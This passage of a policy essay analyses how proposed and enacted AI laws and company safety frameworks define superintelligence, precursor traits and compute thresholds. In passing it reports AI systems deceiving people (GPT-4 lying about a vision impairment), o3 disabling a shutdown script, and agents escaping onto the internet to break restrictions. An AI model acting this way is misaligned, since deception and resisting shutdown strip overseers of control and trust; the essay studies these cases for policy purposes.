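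The introduced wording removes some of this overlap, but its coverage still depends on which humans the bill means. System Y from the earlier example scores at the 60th percentile on every ability, so it would be a superintelligence if the comparison were with typical people, even though any specialist would outperform it in their own field. If the comparison were with the best humans, "most" would still let the bill cover a machine that surpassed every expert in 60% of domains and was useless in the rest. The Future of Life Institute's definition would not cover that machine.

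The phrase "can easily be modified" would stop a company from avoiding the ban by leaving out one component and letting customers add it. But it makes the boundary depend on how other people could modify a system. For example, a new scaffold alone greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A court would have to decide whether such a change was easy, and for whom.

A loose definition matters less when the consequences are mild. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises an earlier bill, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, that also refers to AI able to match or exceed human cognition across most domains. Hawley's bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing to comply. A doubtful case could lead to an unnecessary test under that bill, but to prison under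 the Sanders–Casar bill.

According to Stan, the Sanders–Casar bill's second definition of superintelligence covers any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or leave people powerless. The sponsors' summary had given "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. Undermining a government, which people have done with forged letters, is much easier than disempowering humanity.

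This definition doesn't require general ability, so a narrow system that was extremely good at designing viruses might qualify. But nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, and the answer depends on what people let the system control, as Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power suggests.

### The six precursors

The precursor ban covers much more than either definition of superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The ban would apply even to systems that a company used only internally. Two of the traits are the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

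Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more capacities: to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The remaining one is probably subverting shutdown commands. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, named that as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

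The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, with no minimum probability or time limit. If the six traits are only examples, the phrase might also cover the ability to write code, since people build AI by writing code.

The phrase would have the opposite effect if a court treated it as an extra condition on each listed trait. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat professional players, partly by bluffing. It could deceive humans, so the list alone might ban it. But bluffing at poker seems unlikely to lead to superintelligence, so the extra condition would probably exempt it.

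The test is also vague if the definition of superintelligence is vague. Many present abilities are only a short step from superintelligence if the word means being better than a typical person in most domains. A stricter definition, such as far surpassing every human at essentially everything, puts superintelligence further away and makes it harder to show that a particular trait leads there.

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause that increased sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary form of each crime and estimate its risk, without knowing how much risk was enough. "Could lead to" raises a similar problem, because a judge would have to imagine future AI systems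 and the steps leading to them from the present one. The listed traits are less open to this objection, because a court can hear evidence about whether a particular system hacks into computers.

### Would Claude Fable 5.2 be legal?

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good test of these definitions because it has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards.

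| Element | Main difficulty | Result for Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Matches humans across a broad range of tasks (sponsors' summary) | How many tasks make a broad range | Probably met |
| Beats humans in most domains (introduced bill) | No agreed list of domains or comparison group | Disputed |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No safe direct test | Untestable |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Whether partial automation is enough | Disputed, but plausible |
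| Hacks into computers | Whether safeguards count | Probably met by the underlying model |
| Helps to design weapons of mass destruction | How much help counts as uplift | Disputed |
| Deceives humans | Whether one lie is enough | Met on a literal reading |
| Modifies its own functions | Whether notes and tools count as functions | Disputed |
| Subverts shutdown | How often it must happen | Depends on the test |

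Deception is the easiest trait to establish. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a puzzle that keeps automated programs off a website. When the worker it had hired asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. If one such lie is enough, the bill would cover a model more than three years older than Fable, and probably every large language model since. A court might instead require the system to deceive people regularly, or to do so without anyone setting up the situation.

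The same difficulty affects shutdown. When Palisade Research tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the model disabled a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. A 7% failure rate would be alarming in an emergency brake, but a tester who tried only five times would have about a 70% chance (0.93^5) of seeing no failure.

Safeguards complicate the hacking and weapons traits. If the law is based on the capabilities a system displays, Anthropic could comply by training Fable to refuse, although Mythos might still be illegal. If it is based on underlying capacity, both products would be banned or both allowed, because they share a model. Judging the weapons trait also requires comparing the system's help with what a person could get elsewhere, such as from textbooks or a search engine.

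"Modify its own functions" could include an agent writing new tools for itself or changing the instructions in its scaffold, even if its trained weights stay fixed. If these changes count, many coding agents can modify their own functions.

A system with only one of the traits falls under the precursor ban, so Fable would be covered even if it is uncertain whether it has the others. The precursor ban therefore covers present AI even if no existing system is a superintelligence.

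### Did the sponsors mean to ban present AI?

Reason draws the same conclusion from the sponsors' statements. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The first ability is on the list, and the second closely resembles the item about AI research. In the article, Del Schlangen argues that people might dispute whether doubling the speed of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but that the word "automate" needs no such qualifier.

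A defender of the bill could reply that "automate" needs a clear object, since a calculator automates arithmetic but not an accountant's work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, so Claude had automated part of that process but far from all of it. If the trait requires automating the whole process, Claude lacks it. This reply does not address the alternative condition, "greatly accelerate", or the other five traits.

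The rest of the bill suggests the sponsors expect some advanced AI to remain legal. After the pause, companies could apply to the new department for a charter, submit plans before developing a system and seek approval before releasing it to the public. Roll Call reported that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. If the precursor test banned every leading model, the department would have few advanced systems left to approve. Courts usually avoid reading one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless, so they might interpret the traits more narrowly.

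But the breadth may be deliberate. When Casar announced the bill, he said AI models had already become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and he wanted an immediate ban on such systems. His office and Sanders's cited an incident in July, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Someone who thinks those agents were out of control would not think it a mistake for the ban to cover them.

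Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so a company could create a banned system before realizing it. If the previous model had nearly shown a precursor trait, a prosecutor could argue that training a larger one was reckless. Companies might then avoid building systems well short of what the law prohibits, which opponents would see as a drawback and supporters as the law's purpose.

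The company would also possess the system once training finished. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. That suggests a company might be allowed to repair a model with a precursor trait instead of deleting it, but someone would still have to possess the model during the repair.

Other critics object more to the ban itself than to its wording. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. The Future of Life Institute's statement avoids the objection to permanence, because its prohibition could be lifted once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support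 for building it.

The second objection is that developers outside the United States could carry on. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American restrictions would not depend on them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

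### The case for acting early

Supporters of a ban think it has to apply before a superintelligence exists, because a court order to switch off a machine that could resist human control might be worthless. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot", meaning an incident serious enough to reveal the danger but not irreversible. On this view, the law has to cover precursors to superintelligence, and it will stop some systems that would have been harmless.

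A simple calculation shows why supporters accept such errors. Suppose that banning a harmless system costs society *c* in lost benefits, and allowing a dangerous one causes a loss *L*. If the system is dangerous with probability *p*, banning it is better when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*)

If the loss *L* would be 999 times the cost, a ban is justified at any probability above 0.1%. Someone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone will put *L* much higher, which makes the required probability tiny.

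The calculation assumes that the ban would prevent the loss. If another country would build the system anyway, the benefit shrinks, and a ban in one country might put a less careful developer in the lead. The calculation also treats *p* as known, although nobody yet knows how likely a model able to deceive people is to lead to superintelligence. With a large enough *L*, the same reasoning would justify banning almost any ability, including many unrelated to the danger. So the argument supports acting on weak evidence, but including each of the six traits on the list requires a separate argument.

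Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* responds to the complaint that the category is vague by citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's point that laws often cover categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. It adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a fair reply to someone who wants an exact definition before passing any law, but it is less helpful to a company deciding what to train next month, because experts disagree about the systems now in use.

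Laws on other dangerous technologies cover precursors but don't always ban them. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is also used to make methamphetamine. Because it has a legitimate use, American shops may sell it, but they must keep it behind the counter, check the buyer's identity and limit each person to 3.6 grams a day. Skill at finding security flaws can likewise be used to repair software or to break into it. The Sanders–Casar bill, however, would treat an AI system with that skill more like an unlicensed nuclear weapon, the comparison its sponsors make when explaining the prison terms.

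Sanders and Casar also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. Their announcement quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic saying that they would stop or delay development if they could not make their systems safe. Casar told reporters that leaving such decisions to each company's tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for outside enforcement, but the companies' promises depended on whether safeguards were adequate, whereas the precursor ban depends on whether a system displays a trait.

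### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), it would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bill and the American proposal to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

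The word "operation" extends the ban to people who run a system that somebody else built, perhaps abroad. But the ban's scope depends on the definition of "artificial superintelligence". Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, it would apply to no existing system. Under the "match or exceed" wording in the American sponsors' summary, it might apply to systems that British companies use every day. Sobel told the Guardian that he wanted "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created", which would require a clear definition of the term.

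More than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to support the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. Such an agreement would partly answer the objection that British law cannot stop a laboratory in California or Beijing.

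The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member without a government post make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government support, because they compete for a few Friday sittings and a single objection can block one that the House has not had time to debate. The second reading of Sobel's bill, when members debate its general principles, was scheduled for Friday 13 November.

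### Banning recursive self-improvement instead

In November, Casar proposed a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI was "a really important priority" for the next Congress and that some Republicans might support it. He wanted the restriction to last until people had better control of the situation, so it might be temporary, unlike the ban on superintelligence.

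This approach has an advantage over banning superintelligence because it targets a process that could cause rapid change rather than a level of ability that is hard to recognise. But the proposal doesn't yet have a workable definition. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Reason found that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the precursor about automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

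If "recursive self-improvement" means using AI to help make better AI, it is already routine. Programmers use models to write training software, and DeepSeek trained smaller models on examples generated by a larger one. A ban on recursive self-improvement in this broad sense would stop ordinary development at every leading company.

A ban on research without people would have the opposite fault of allowing too much. A company that automated 99% of its research and made that part 100 times as fast would work about 50 times as fast overall, by the formula in the earlier discussion of research speed. It could comply with the law by keeping a few employees to do the remaining 1%, even though it would progress much faster than anything the sponsors are worried about today.

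Legislators could instead limit the speed-up, which "greatly accelerate" seems to refer to. They would need a numerical limit and a way to measure the speed-up. METR's estimates of the change in Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the choice of method would determine whether the company exceeded a legal limit of 2. The measurement also covers a company's whole research effort, not a particular model.

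For that reason, a ban on recursive self-improvement would probably have to regulate what developers do rather than which models they own. For example, a law could forbid companies from letting AI agents choose, start and approve the training of their own successors unless a person consents at each stage. Inspectors could check records of who approved a training run without first deciding whether the model was an AGI. They would still have to find out whether that person understood what they were approving.

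## Does counting training computation give a cleaner line?

The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill identifies advanced AI by training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and does not depend on the definition of superintelligence. Laws in the European Union, California and New York also use training compute. Legislators care more about what a model can do and what harm it might cause. Those are hard to measure, so governments use compute as a stand-in for both, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains.

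Compute suits this purpose because developers can count it and can estimate it before training starts. A government can therefore require a risk assessment before the model is built. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry, since few companies can afford the largest training runs.

### Estimating the number of operations

For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

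Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, and 20 trillion would take 1.2 × 10^25. The EU's stricter rules for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 operations, which this model would reach at about 16.7 trillion tokens, with no abrupt change in its abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, but thresholds set discrete boundaries.

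The formula can give a badly wrong result if someone enters the wrong number of parameters. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The right number to enter is 37 billion, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's limit. Entering 671 billion instead gives 6 × 10^25, six times the limit.

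Another method calculates training computation from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the developer keeps them busy 40% of the time, they perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. An inspector with access to a data centre's records could use this calculation to check a developer's figure.

### The rules in December 2026

| Law or bill | Category | Training compute | Status |
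|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | Over 10^23, as an indication | In force |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Over 10^25, as a presumption | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model | Over 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier model | Over 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Advanced AI system | Over 10^26 | Proposed |
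| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier model | Over 10^26 | Proposed |

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks are enough. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find this test fairly easy to apply (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

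The second half of the test still concerns ability. A chess program would not qualify even if it were trained with ten times the required compute, because it produces only chess moves.

The systemic-risk category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add a model below the limit if it is equally capable or influential. The limit therefore determines only who must argue for a different classification. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has broad leeway in judging which models match "the most advanced".

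A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one if the change is significant. The guidelines generally presume a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Most modifications use much less. When OpenAI turned the largest GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, the extra training used less than 2% of GPT-3's training compute.

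The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change these limits. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending regulation, lists eleven changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and two new prohibitions. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

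California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models that are general in design and took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the text published by CounselStack, that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, such as publishing how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

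New York's lawmakers first approved a version of the RAISE Act that covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to JD Supra, that version also covered models costing over $5 million that developers had distilled from larger ones. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses California's simpler definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It has no separate rule for distilled models.

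Senator Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Its testing requirement applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The system need not be general, so the requirement could cover a program that only forecasts the weather. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence, but developers' duties don't depend on that definition. The bill uses it only for a Department of Energy study of whether AI is likely to reach that stage.

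### How clean is the count?

A limit of 10^25 operations is exact, but people can still disagree about which operations to count. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, include the computation used to generate artificial training data. California's definition mentions training runs, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the generation of data. Suppose a small model is trained with 2 × 10^24 operations on examples that a larger model used 9 × 10^24 operations to generate. Counting the operations used to generate the examples raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is just over the limit.

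Modifications raise the question of whose computation counts. If four companies improved the same model in turn, each adding 30% of the original training compute, the final model would have had 2.2 times the original's training compute, but none of the four would have crossed the EU's one-third threshold. The Commission could still find one of the changes significant, since it judges each case individually. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the developer has used or intends to use. A company that added a little training to somebody else's frontier model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition.

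Estimates of training computation can also be wrong. The planned run of 15 trillion tokens was only 10% below the EU's limit, so if the estimate was slightly low, the run could actually be over the limit. Outsiders often can't check these estimates because many leading developers no longer publish their models' size or training data.

These disputes are narrower than disputes about which tasks an AGI must master. The amount of computation used is a matter of fact, and the developer normally has records of it. Two auditors with the same records should arrive at similar totals, and most models are far from any limit. Training compute is an imprecise way to sort models near a limit, but it is much cleaner than any definition based on human ability.

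### Does the count track ability?

The same amount of training computation can produce different levels of ability. DeepMind used roughly equal computation to train two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

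Later models reached similar scores with much less training computation. Google's PaLM (2022) scored about 69% on MMLU after roughly 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got almost the same score after about 7.5 × 10^22, around a thirtieth as much. That is too little to meet even the EU's indicative test for a general-purpose model. However, Phi-3-mini's developers acknowledged that it was too small to store much factual knowledge.

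DeepSeek-R1 is a more awkward case for the EU's higher limit. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further in reasoning, and outsiders estimate that the total training took around 4 × 10^24 operations. In January 2025 R1 scored 79.8% on a demanding mathematics competition, slightly ahead of the 79.2% for o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. R1 matched one of the most advanced models at mathematics with less than half the compute needed to trigger the presumption.

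A compute threshold can also overstate a model's capabilities. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Under the EU's test, GPT-4 would still be presumed to match the most advanced models, although GPT-5 scored more than twice as high on the AGI scale by Hendrycks and colleagues.

A model can also become more capable without further training, through a better scaffold or more inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute rules and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling could undermine limits based on training compute, because a model below the limit might be run long enough to perform like one above it. But the gains have limits, and a model as weak as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000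 times as much inference compute.

Adding inference compute to the total would create a new difficulty because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on who uses the model and for what. The same model could be below the limit when a student asks it for a recipe and above it when a company runs ten thousand copies for a week. The developer could not know the total before release.

The link between compute and danger is even weaker, because it varies with the subject. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. SB 53 has no lower threshold for biological models, and it applies only to models designed for generality. A specialised model for designing viruses would fall outside the law however much compute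 it used, even if it created the kind of catastrophic risk described in the law.

California's legislators knew their definition would miss some risks. In a finding reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

### Fixed limits and changing models

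Both kinds of error get worse over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed to about a third each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A few weeks later, models below the EU's limit could have it.

A growing number of models exceed the fixed thresholds. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones rising each year. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the forecast is right and the unit doesn't grow, it will have between four and five models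 above 10^25 per staff member by the end of 2028.

So regulators have a reason to lower the limit and a reason to raise it. Lowering it would keep a given ability inside the law as algorithms improve, and raising it would keep the number of regulated models manageable. How easily they can do either varies:

- In the EU, the Commission can change the number without passing a new law, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out.
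- Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by a joint resolution.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the limit at least every two years but could only raise it.

The last of these is an odd choice. Under the bill, officials are to take better algorithms into account, but better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the limit.

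The limit could also move with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a limit that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, and forecasts that it would add about 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit an agency with a small staff. But a model's legal category would then depend on what other companies did. For example, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and helped people make a biological weapon would leave the category as soon as a competitor finished a run of 3 × 10^27, even though it was no safer than before.

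Proposals for international treaties differ widely on how much training compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits on training compute. Their thresholds for prohibiting training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. People who agree that some training runs are too dangerous to allow can therefore disagree about nearly every large model that now exists.

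### A filter or a boundary?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since better data, further training and more inference can all make a model more capable than its original training would suggest. No one can reliably predict which dangerous ability will appear at which scale, either. If governments use thresholds anyway, she wanted the thresholds to change with the technology and account for more than compute.

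Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. They defend compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but say it should not be the only basis for deciding what a developer has to do about them. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because regulators can use compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to choose the safeguards.

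A compute threshold does little harm when it flags a harmless model, because a capability test can soon correct the mistake, as it would for GPT-4. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, because a model below the threshold doesn't trigger a test. DeepSeek-R1 would be such a case if its ability at mathematics came with dangerous abilities. The EU has a partial remedy because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use compute as a strict condition, so their main duties don't apply to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however dangerous it proves to be.

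Heim and Koessler also recommend research on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since the base year, 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.5 × 10^26. Effective compute would track ability more closely, but it would be less simple than a raw count, because someone would first have to measure the improvement in algorithms, and the result would depend on which benchmarks they used.

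Later defenders of compute thresholds have tried to fix how computation is counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and covers ways developers could evade them, such as distilling or reusing an existing model. Counting the larger model's training computation toward the distilled model's total would close part of that loophole. New York's first version of RAISE included the $5 million rule for distilled models for the same purpose. *Beyond Training* treats compute as a useful first screen but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

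This evidence supports using a compute threshold to select models for testing more than using it to decide which models are dangerous. At any one time, the developers who use the most compute tend to have the most capable models, so most of the models worth testing will exceed a recently set threshold. The threshold is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous, and it gets worse each year it isn't updated.

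### Regulating developers instead

A government could regulate companies by their size instead of sorting individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), suggesting a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves: how well it guards its models against theft, how it uses them internally, and whether it investigates warning signs. Those practices cover all of its models, including ones it never releases.

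The approach also avoids some of the problems with counting, because a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI remains covered whether it spends the money on one large training run, many small ones or inference.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July with support from both parties. It would override the main parts of the California and New York laws. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, and its duties would grow with its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

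| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Reports on new models and on serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

A June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had relied on revenue alone, so a start-up that had trained a frontier model but sold nothing would not have counted as a frontier developer. The July bill includes such a company, but only in the lowest tier. It could spend $3 billion on AI and still not need a plan or an audit, because the large tier requires revenue as well as spending.

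Money, like compute, is an imperfect measure of danger. DeepSeek put the cost of computing time for V3's main training at under $6 million, excluding earlier research, so a small company with a dangerous model might stay in a low tier for years. Dollar limits are as arbitrary as limits on operations, and a company just below one has the same reason to stay there. The FRONTIER Act also still relies on a compute threshold, because a company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations falls outside all three tiers, however much it earns or spends.

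## How do AI companies decide that a model has crossed a danger threshold?

A compute or spending limit can identify which models deserve closer examination. Governments have left much of that examination to the companies, and the leading companies have written their own policies for it. These policies set danger thresholds rather than sorting models into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. A danger threshold is a level of a particular hazardous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

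Companies that judge one hazard at a time don't have to combine unlike abilities into a single rating. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph might still help someone make a biological weapon, and its bad counting doesn't affect its biology rating. But each hazard comes in degrees, and the tests for it are imperfect.

### The three main frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) followed a year later. The table summarises each company's thresholds for three hazards, with Google DeepMind's based on its September 2025 wording.

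| Company | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. CB-2: can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | No threshold in this policy | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | High: helps novices to make known weapons. Critical: helps an expert to develop a very dangerous new one, or does the work without people | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research |
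| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low or moderate resources to cause severe additional harm | Helps with major attacks enough to cause severe additional harm | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or fully automates the work of a research team |

At CB-1, Anthropic uses ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. Separate AI programs called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous ones, though vetted users can apply for exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and guards the trained model against theft. At CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. At the threshold for AI research, the required measures are complete records of important development work and more ambitious security projects. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough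 access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors.

These are Anthropic's plans for itself. The company recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet them alone. For CB-2, for example, it says developers should make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal the model.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the stricter first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

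OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says that the response to High depends on the hazard. For biology, it lists both security controls and safeguards against misuse, but for AI research it lists only security controls. It also says that OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for Critical.

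At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" undergoes a safety case review before external release. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this review as a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For advanced AI research abilities, the company extended the review to large-scale internal use.

### How the wording has changed

All three companies have revised their thresholds, and some of the revisions concern the idea of levels. Anthropic originally used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, so an "ASL-3 model" was a capability category, but in October 2024 it restricted the term to safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A single set of levels did not fit because a model might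 need stronger safeguards for biology long before it needed them for AI research.

Anthropic has changed the AI research threshold repeatedly. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the progress itself. The difference is large because gains multiply from year to year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, two years' progress in one year would make it 81 times as effective (nine times nine) rather than 18.

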